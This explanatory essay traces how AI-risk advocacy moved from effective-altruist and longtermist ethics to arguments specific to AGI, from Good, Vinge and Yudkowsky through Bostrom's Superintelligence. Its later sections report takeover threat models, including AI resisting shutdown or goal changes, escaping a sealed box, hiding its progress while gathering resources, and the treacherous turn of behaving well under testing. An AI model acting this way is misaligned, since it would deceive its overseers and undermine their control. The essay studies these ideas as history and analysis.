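# How AI-risk advocacy moved from effective-altruist ethics to arguments about artificial general intelligence

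## Effective altruism, longtermism and the two ways of arguing about AI

AI-risk advocacy is public argument and organising to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that they should act to prevent it. For years many of its best-known advocates presented this work as part of effective altruism (EA), an ethical movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good, whatever the cause. Later they also presented it as part of longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be one of today's key moral priorities. In the 2020s many advocates left both out of their case and argued only from the effects that very capable AI would have, mainly on people already alive.

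### Effective altruism and its causes

The effective altruism movement grew out of Giving What We Can, which two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that the idea was to calculate which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. A careers-advice project, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011, and the two groups needed a shared legal entity before they could pay staff. That December, seventeen people voted on a name for it and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. They did not expect the public to see the name, but within about two years the whole movement was using the phrase "effective altruism".

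In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes effective altruism as two projects, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and acting on the answer. "Good" tentatively means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He deliberately left out any duty to give, so that people with quite different moral views could take part. The definition also leaves open how much weight future people should get, so effective altruists in this sense need not be longtermists, and many are not.

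The movement's distinguishing practice is ranking causes against each other. MacAskill calls the underlying attitude cause-neutrality. A donor, or a graduate choosing a career, starts with no favourite problem and chooses the one where the same effort helps most. In practice, effective altruists have settled mainly on global poverty and health, animal welfare, and existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparably final). In his examples from 2016, MacAskill credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make AI safety a normal topic in machine learning.

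The balance among these causes has shifted. In a 2017 opt-in survey of the movement, 41% named extreme poverty as a top cause, 16% AI, and 10% animal welfare. That year Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement (now Coefficient Giving), spent $118 million on global health and development and $43 million on risks from advanced AI. In the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risks shared the top of the ranking with global health and poverty. Funding has shifted less than attention. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but says that global health has received much more money for many years. Trump administration officials were attacking the movement by name over AI at the time, which gave him some reason to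 emphasize its global health work.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Replying to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it should be *the* key priority. He prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it and thinks both views usually lead to the same actions.

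*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is the academic defence of strong longtermism. It makes two claims about the most important decisions that people face today. The first is that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts surprisingly late, say a hundred years after the decision.

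In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Under the second condition, a tyranny that could never end would count even if it killed nobody, while a horrible tyranny that lasted a decade would not, because humanity could recover.

### AGI, superintelligence and the alignment problem

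Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and some writers don't use the term. In *Post 45*, a February 2022 blog post, Nanda lists three properties that would make a system worrying: it outperforms people at some important and difficult tasks, it makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it would gain by having power over people. For the full reasoning, he refers readers to a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith summarised the report in a lecture to Harvard students, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*.

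Greaves and MacAskill use "superintelligence" to mean artificial systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult because a system can find unexpected ways to satisfy its objective, and because the right objective is notoriously hard to write down.

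### The rationalists

A newcomer to this subject soon meets a second community. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a blog and forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in February 2009, the same year as Giving What We Can. They study probability and cognitive bias in the hope of reasoning better, and the danger of a superintelligence is one of their main interests. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute back in 2000, so organised work on superintelligence is older than organised effective altruism. (Some critics go further and say that EA itself was about AI from the start.)

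The two groups overlap only partly. According to *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a personal essay written in May 2025, a quarter of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey identified as effective altruists. Of respondents to that year's EA Survey, 7% had first learned of EA through LessWrong, down from 31% in an early survey of 813 self-described effective altruists. The essayist was posting on LessWrong in 2011, before EA had a name, about taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and recalls going to rationalist meetups for the ideas but hosting EA meetups to build a movement that saved lives. The two scenes barely mix in some cities but mix a good deal in the San Francisco Bay Area.

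### Two arguments for one conclusion

The wider ethical case for reducing AI risk rests on premises about doing the most good or about future generations. In its longtermist form it runs roughly like this:

1. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now.
2. Their lives matter too, so losing the whole future would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.
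3. Advanced AI could cause extinction, or could fix a bad state of the world in place for good.
4. Work done now can lower the chance of that, if only slightly.
5. So reducing AI risk is among the best uses of money and careers, even if the chance of catastrophe is small.

The AGI-specific case rests on claims about what AGI or superintelligence will do, and needs no unusual moral premise:

1. Developers may well build AI that matches and then surpasses people within the lifetimes of those now alive.
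2. Making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend is hard, and nobody has a reliable method.
3. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to take power from people and might succeed, so there is a real chance, at least 1%, that AI kills everyone.
4. Almost any moral view counts the death of everyone alive as a disaster.
5. Work done now can lower the chance of that.
6. So reducing AI risk deserves a great deal of money and many careers.

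Both arguments hold only if AI is dangerous and effort can reduce the danger. They differ in whose lives they rely on and in how likely a catastrophe must be for the conclusion to follow.

Greaves and MacAskill put numbers on the longtermist version by estimating how many people are still to come. The estimate depends heavily on the most expansive futures. Even a 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so they consider their main estimate of 10²⁴ modest. For sceptics, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which is ten billion people per century for a million years, all on Earth.

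One objection is that the effects of anything done today will fade long before most of those people are born. They answer that some states of the world persist. Extinction does, and so might rule by a superintelligence, whether it seized power itself or inherited that power from a dictator who had built his goals into it. An action that changes the odds of ending up in one such state rather than another therefore has lasting effects.

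They then compare what $100 buys. Spent on bednets it saves about 0.025 lives in the near term, at around $4,000 a life. Spent on the following it saves, in expected future lives or their equivalent:

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
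| Reducing risks from superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the AI row beats bednets in every column, but its inputs have the least evidence behind them. The asteroid figures start from a survey with a known budget, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say outright that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety work. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative, and that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by a relative 1%.

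If only the eight billion or so people alive today count, and every AI catastrophe would kill all of them, the same figures imply that $100 of AI work saves about 0.008 lives, roughly a third of what bednets save. On those assumptions, AI work beats bednets only if future generations count too. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the threshold in Nanda's post, rather than 0.1%, the result is 0.08 lives, about three times what bednets save. (This assumes that $1 billion still averts 1% of catastrophes, and nobody really knows what it would avert.) The AGI-specific case therefore avoids a contested claim about ethics by relying on a bolder claim about AI, that catastrophe is much more likely.

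Nanda calls his own claims "really weird" and says a newcomer is right to be sceptical of them, though he puts the chance of extinction from AI at probably 10–20%. He is also a good test of whether the case for AI safety work can do without the ethics, because he works on AI safety full-time while rejecting much of the usual philosophy. He doubts total utilitarianism and has some sympathy for the person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in practice often those already alive. He reports that these views make no important difference to what he does.

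So the two arguments persuade different people. Someone who gives no weight to the unborn can accept the AGI-specific case, provided they believe the forecast. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred thousand will find little in that case, but could still accept the longtermist one, since a tiny reduction in risk multiplied by 10²⁴ lives is an enormous number. (Whether tiny probabilities should be allowed to dominate a decision like this is a separate dispute, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on it.)

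The arguments also differ slightly on what counts as the disaster. Longtermists think a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people, because survivors might rebuild and have descendants. Nanda says he does not care as much about the distinction, because the collapse of civilisation is bad enough for him.

### What "narrowing" can mean

Saying that the case for worrying about AI narrowed in the 2020s could mean three different things. Advocates might rely on fewer moral premises, for instance by dropping longtermism. They might work on fewer causes, moving from malaria and factory farming to AI. Or they might make more specific claims about AI, moving from a general worry about powerful technology to a forecast with a date and a mechanism. One such claim is the discontinuity assumption, that AI capability will jump suddenly and leave one system far ahead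 of everything else.

These changes happened at different times, and later sections specify which is at issue. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill still defended the most demanding moral premise, but their account of AI takeover was already quite specific. In it, a human-level system redesigns itself, quickly becomes superintelligent, gathers resources and removes the people in its way. They took much of this account from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eight months later, Nanda dropped most of the moral philosophy and gave a less specific account of AI, without a sudden jump. His post still argues for two causes, AI and engineered pandemics, and he gives the pandemics at least a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in his lifetime.

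The record on causes is also mixed. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* follows the movement's surveys from 2015. Support for most causes peaked around 2020, and several, including climate change, mental health and nuclear security, were at their lowest levels by 2024. Support for work on AI risks rose steadily, but so did support for animal welfare. Asked in an *EA Survey* how they would divide resources, respondents on average gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks, 18.7% to farmed animals and 16% to other existential risks. These are the views of people inside the movement, and an advocate can speak to the public only about AI while privately donating to a malaria fund.

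## How AI risk was argued before 2014

Long before anyone argued for worrying about AI because of how many people could live in the future, a few writers expected machines to take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces the idea to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would rule the Earth and that people should destroy every one of them. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Neither man needed a theory of ethics to explain why this would be bad, since most readers would dislike the prospect anyway.

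### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

Later writers kept returning to an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the first ultraintelligent machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

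The argument leaves out how fast the intelligence explosion would go. If each generation of machines is only slightly better than the last, or takes much longer to design, the process could last decades or stall. Much of the later disagreement about AI risk is about how fast machines would improve.

"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) opens with I. J. Good's claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Much of the paper is about the brain, and how a theory of memory and meaning might help someone build the machine. Good writes little about the danger beyond the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

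Good expressed more worry elsewhere. As Muehlhauser records, he wrote in 1959 that the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he proposed an association to discuss safeguards, and argued that an off switch would not be enough because the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also touched on ethics, writing that a world of unconscious machines and no people would have zero value, which he thought better than many human societies, where most people had lived in misery. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 note in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that the word "survival" in that first sentence should be "extinction".

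Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he complained that Good had not followed up the most disturbing consequences of his own argument. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he'd be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

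Vinge then considered how people might stay in charge. They could lock the machine up, but he compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, such a prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. People could instead build rules into the machine's mind, but he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He thought laws against building it would fail for much the same reason, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got the advantage first. Extinction was one possible result, but he didn't think it was the scariest, given how people treat animals.

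Most of the AGI-specific case is already in Vinge's essay. The weak part is the last step, the claim that work done now can help. Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, and he offered only the hope that people might set slightly better starting conditions. He had hoped to find that enhancing human intelligence was safer than building AI from scratch, but he ended the essay unsure.

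The astronomer Martin Rees was unimpressed. As Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts, Rees placed Vinge at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. (Rees was no optimist. In the same 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100.)

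### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

Yudkowsky set up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build the superhuman AI that Vinge feared. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled that when he was younger he had assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out the right morality for itself, so the sooner one existed the better. By June 2001 he no longer relied on that assumption, but he still wanted to build such a mind quickly.

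In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe how to design a "Friendly" AI, one that would benefit people and not harm them. Because such a system might quickly improve itself far beyond the human level, he ruled out any safeguard that relied on its being stupid or misinformed. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. The AI would therefore need good goals and have to understand them well enough to correct its programmers' mistakes.

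Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about Friendly AI. A sceptic might imagine an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and converts the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that this example is convincing only because we all know that such behaviour is unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood whatever lets us make that judgement, they might not have to compromise on the design. Once a Friendly AI existed, he saw no good reason why it should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence". In the headings of his policy chapter, he put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishing the technology, and a plus sign beside selective support.

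The Institute turned from building advanced AI to worrying about its safety some time in the following years. Burden could not find a clear date for this change, but notes that Yudkowsky came to regard most of his pre-2002 work as obsolete. Ough writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI "had turned to terror" by the time he began working with Bostrom. By about 2010, the Institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

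Yudkowsky's best-known argument from this period appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The finished chapter is largely about how people misunderstand AI by picturing it as a sort of person and expecting it to be kind or resentful, as a person might be. Yudkowsky argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that an AI from elsewhere in that space could lack every human motive.

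He described two ways for well-meaning programmers to fail. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it turns out to be a bad idea, as if someone had programmed in communism. In a technical failure, the system doesn't do what they thought it would. His example of a technical failure was a proposal to make machines love us by training them to recognise happy faces and voices. A superintelligence trained this way might fill everything in its reach with molecular smiley faces, because they would pass the same test. This scenario is much like the story that had not troubled him in 2001.

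He also argued that there might be no time to react. In the first nuclear reactor, a tiny change in one number separated a reaction that died out from one that kept growing, and he thought self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold. Hardly any of the chapter is about why extinction would be bad.

Two other arguments from 2008 were also mostly about how AI would behave. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program in this behavior, since a robot that is turned off cannot win at chess. Late that year the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online about whether AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities. They disagreed over the discontinuity assumption described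 in the first section. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across the economy, so that no single project got far ahead, while Yudkowsky thought one system could get far ahead.

### One danger on a long list

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, knew Yudkowsky from a 1990s mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to improve human bodies and lifespans radically through technology. He came to AI by listing everything that might end humanity's prospects. The most familiar group in his 2002 paper is the "bangs", sudden disasters that cause extinction, which he ranked roughly by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth of eleven, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. That entry is one paragraph long, and its example is very like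 the one Yudkowsky had discussed the year before, in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device.

AI appears again among the "shrieks", futures in which humanity outgrows its present limits but achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable. A superintelligence might take over and carry out faulty goals, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on everyone.

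Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the combined probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no separate figure for AI. He also wanted superintelligence to be developed early. He reasoned that people would eventually have to face its dangers, and that once it existed it could help with other dangers, for instance by speeding up defences against nanotechnology. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued similarly in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that a culture without them would eventually be destroyed by a virus or an asteroid.

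The paper makes fairly little ethical argument. Bostrom mentions future generations as one of several reasons to treat existential risks as a special category, saying that counting those generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much we discount future benefits. His practical advice is a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The rule gives AI no special status, so someone who follows it should also care about pandemics and asteroids, according to how likely they are and how much anyone can do about them.

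In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods call Bostrom's bar for an existential risk unnecessarily high, because events that cause suffering on a planetary scale fall below it if humanity survives. Bostrom had said explicitly that such events could still be extremely horrible. But a rule of maximising the chance of avoiding one kind of disaster does give the others lower priority.

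### The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how large that factor for future generations might be. He began by asking how many lives humanity loses by being slow to settle space.

Nick Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. By one published estimate, a star's energy could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who don't want to count simulated people, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star.

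| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

Bostrom argued that whether space colonisation happens at all matters far more than how soon it happens. Bringing it forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last only years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

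He didn't show how he got that figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a settled supercluster lasted a billion years and each year were equally good, one extra percentage point of probability would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Galaxies should last longer than a billion years, hence "over". The number of people per star cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison, so safety would outweigh speed by the same margin with only ten people per star. The enormous populations matter when someone compares existential risk with a cause outside the calculation, such as malaria, as Greaves and MacAskill did eighteen years later.

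The conclusion depends on the ethical assumptions that future lives are worth living, that their value adds up at least partly across people, and that distance in time doesn't count against them too much. It also depends on someone being able to change the probability of disaster. Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on that probability would outweigh any effect on timing, but he didn't name a project that would have such an effect. *Astronomical Waste* hardly mentions AI. To get from the paper to AI safety work, a reader has to add the claims that AI is a large part of existential risk and that somebody knows how to reduce it.

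Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, on which only existing people count. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He put this "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, and called reducing existential risk very important but not completely dominating. He didn't multiply the loss by a probability. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 2.4 billion years of life, as if 60 million people each died 40 years early.

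He then added a complication. Some people alive in 2003 might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of colonisation, perhaps for billions of subjective years, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. Those people lose an enormous amount if humanity goes extinct, but they also lose it if they die of old age first. Someone with a person-affecting view would therefore have to weigh safety against speed, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety. (Writers on AI still use versions of this calculation to argue about whether to delay.)

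### The moral case in 2013

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which Bostrom published in 2013, made the wider ethical case harder to dismiss as a calculation about space colonies. Bostrom estimated that if Earth remains habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, 10¹⁶ people will live ordinary-length lives on it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He also argued, without relying on utilitarianism, that people today may be badly wrong about what is valuable, and that if humanity survives with its options open, later generations have a chance to find out.

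In his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead gave the philosophical defence that Bostrom had mostly left out of his short papers. Beckstead argued that humanity might last for millions, billions or even trillions of years, that how well history goes depends on how well each period goes, and that a period does not matter less because it comes later. He concluded that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop. He spent much of the thesis addressing objections, including those from person-affecting views.

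In a May 2013 post, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead argued that Bostrom's reasoning applies not only to avoiding extinction but also to smaller changes that leave the future permanently a little better or worse. This strengthens the ethical argument but weakens its link to AI, because if small lasting changes count, better institutions or better values might matter as much as preventing any particular disaster. An advocate for AI safety then has to show that AI is the best area to work on.

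### A funder turns the Singularity Institute down

By then the people working on AI risk and the founders of effective altruism knew each other well. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and one of his early hires was Toby Ord of Giving What We Can. According to Ough, the institute's first research agenda was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. The institute spent more time on AI in the early 2010s, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on catastrophic risks grew into *Superintelligence*.

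In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and would later run Open Philanthropy, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining at length why he would not recommend donating to the institute.

Karnofsky's main objections were about AI. Yudkowsky planned to prove mathematically that an AI's goals were safe before turning it on. Karnofsky thought that a superintelligence pursuing any fixed set of goals would still be extraordinarily dangerous, because one mistake in the theory could be fatal. He preferred what he called a tool, an AI that gives advice and leaves people to decide. Google Maps displays the best route but doesn't control the car, and a very powerful AI could perhaps work the same way. He also thought the Institute's scenario was less likely than it sounded, because it required many separate claims to be true together.

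He also complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and little to show for its work, and that its staff seemed too confident in their own rationality.

Karnofsky agreed that reducing the risk of global catastrophes, especially ones that might cause extinction, was a promising cause for philanthropy, and GiveWell was already planning to look into it. But he didn't think that caring about a cause obliged anyone to fund the only group working on it. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the whole future would justify a donation, because he distrusted expected-value estimates based on so little evidence.

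Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director at the time, conceded many of the organisational criticisms and said that things were improving. Yudkowsky answered the point about tools by arguing that Google Maps is safe because "shortest travel time" is easy to specify and a driver can look at the route. A superhuman planner would need a standard for what makes a plan good in order to choose a few to show out of a vast number. If that standard is wrong, people may not notice, because they can't foresee everything that a superhuman plan would do. This is a good reply to the claim that tools avoid the alignment problem, but it barely addresses the complaint that too many things had to be true at once.

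GiveWell's later page, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, describes a similar starting point. Its researchers first thought the topic worth looking into because the potential stakes were high and it seemed to be getting little attention. The moral argument was enough for at least these early funders to start an investigation, but they needed better evidence about AI before they would fund much.

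### Which argument is older?

If the AGI-specific case means the claim that very intelligent machines may escape human control, it is older than the case based on future generations. Good made this claim decades before *Astronomical Waste*, and Vinge made it years before. Effective altruism did not yet have a name when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated. Advocates who now leave out future generations are making an argument that earlier writers also made without them.

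But the moral idea also has a history outside AI. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan, writing about nuclear war, estimated that extinction would prevent the lives of some 500 trillion people. The following year, in *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that losing the last 1% of people would be far worse than losing the first 99%. In 2002 and 2003, Bostrom added a framework that applied this reasoning to AI too.

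Early writing about AI also considered people who did not yet exist. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the consequences of success or failure grow the farther ahead one looks, and that "the future of humanity" was at stake. If things went well, he hoped for endless life and growth for everyone, including new beings that people would create. He didn't calculate anything, and his warnings didn't depend on this hope, but it was a large part of why he wanted superintelligence.

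The change in the 2020s was partly a return to earlier arguments, mainly in how advocates described the danger. Their proposals were quite different. In 1965 Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and in 1993 Vinge thought nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky, who had put a minus sign beside regulation in 2001, called in *Time* in 2023 for governments to shut down large AI training runs everywhere.

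## What Bostrom's Superintelligence argued and whom it influenced

Before 2014, most writing on AI risk was in conference papers, edited volumes and blog posts. Bostrom, an Oxford professor, set out the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), published by Oxford University Press. He began by comparing people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. If people build machines much cleverer than themselves, human fate will depend on what the machines do. People can choose what they build, but Bostrom thought they would probably have only one chance to choose well, because a superintelligence with bad goals would stop anyone from correcting or replacing it.

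Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that such a machine would arrive this century, but he did not claim that it was close. Most of the book is about what happens after it arrives. He also warned that many of his points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: writing AI software, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, improving biological brains (for instance by selecting embryos), connecting brains to computers, and organising people into far better networks. He expected machines to surpass biological brains in the end. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, and a digital mind is easy to copy and edit. This part of his argument requires only that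 much better minds are possible and that somebody will eventually build one.

Bostrom called a machine's rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate treaties and researchers time to try one safety method after another. People might not notice a fast one until it was over, so the outcome would depend on what they had prepared beforehand.

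To think about the speed, he wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but at a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system starts to supply most of it. From then on, every improvement also makes the system better at improving itself, and if recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially.

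In one of his worked examples it grows even faster. Suppose that before the crossover people put in a constant effort and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce repeated doublings only if the system gets easier to improve as it gets better, so recalcitrance must already be falling. Now let it keep falling in the same way while the system adds its own effort to theirs. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover capability has grown a thousandfold. (In the equation it becomes infinite at 18 months, but physical limits would intervene first.)

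This result depends heavily on the assumed recalcitrance. If each gain made the next one harder in proportion, the same self-improving system would advance at a fairly steady pace and never explode. Bostrom had reasons to expect recalcitrance to drop around human level. Once the software works, its owners can buy much more hardware for it, and the system can quickly absorb what is on the internet. But he admitted that nobody knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve, and he concluded only that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one.

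### One system far ahead

Bostrom next asked whether the leading project would get a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. He estimated how long the second country took to catch up with the first in six military and space technologies of the twentieth century. The gap was about one month for human spaceflight, 49 months for the atomic bomb, and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A one-month lead is more than enough if a takeoff lasts days, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

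A moderate takeoff could leave one project dominant or several in competition. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Because most of the growth comes at the end, the leader's initially small advantage becomes very large.

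The people running the project might use this advantage, or the system might use it against them. Bostrom sketched a takeover in which the system could improve itself, hide its progress while it gathered money, computers and human helpers, and act openly only when nobody could stop it. In a version he took from Yudkowsky, the AI designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from online laboratories and persuades a gullible person to mix the vials, which gives it a primitive nanotechnology. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on such details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any person could.

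### What a superintelligence would want

None of this implies that a superintelligence would do anything harmful. For that, Bostrom relied on two theses in chapter 7.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent could use a great deal of that skill just to count grains of sand. He thought pointless goals might even be more likely, because a programmer can easily write code that counts the digits of pi but doesn't know how to write code that measures human flourishing. When he was younger, Yudkowsky had assumed that a machine would become kind simply because it was clever. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on that, though a superintelligence could still have good goals.

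The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Omohundro had argued something similar in 2008. The intermediate goals Bostrom listed were self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's goals is perhaps the least obvious. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer if someone changed that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

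The two theses undermine an obvious safety test, which is to keep an AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves well. If an AI with bad goals understands its situation, it will also behave well in order to be released. It stops cooperating once it is too strong for anyone to resist. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

Bostrom described how people might miss the danger. If driverless cars and military robots had fewer accidents as they got smarter over the years, people would conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer AI. Anyone who still objected would face a long history of other people's false alarms, a large industry, and excellent test results. The AI need not have planned this from the start. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may be helpful and charming until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

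In chapter 8 Bostrom combined these steps. The first superintelligence might be able to decide the future. Its final goal could easily have nothing to do with human welfare, and it would probably still have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats. People could be threats, and they could also be resources, because their bodies contain useful atoms. He concluded that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, meaning what happens without a special effort to prevent it. Much of the rest of the book is about what that effort might be.

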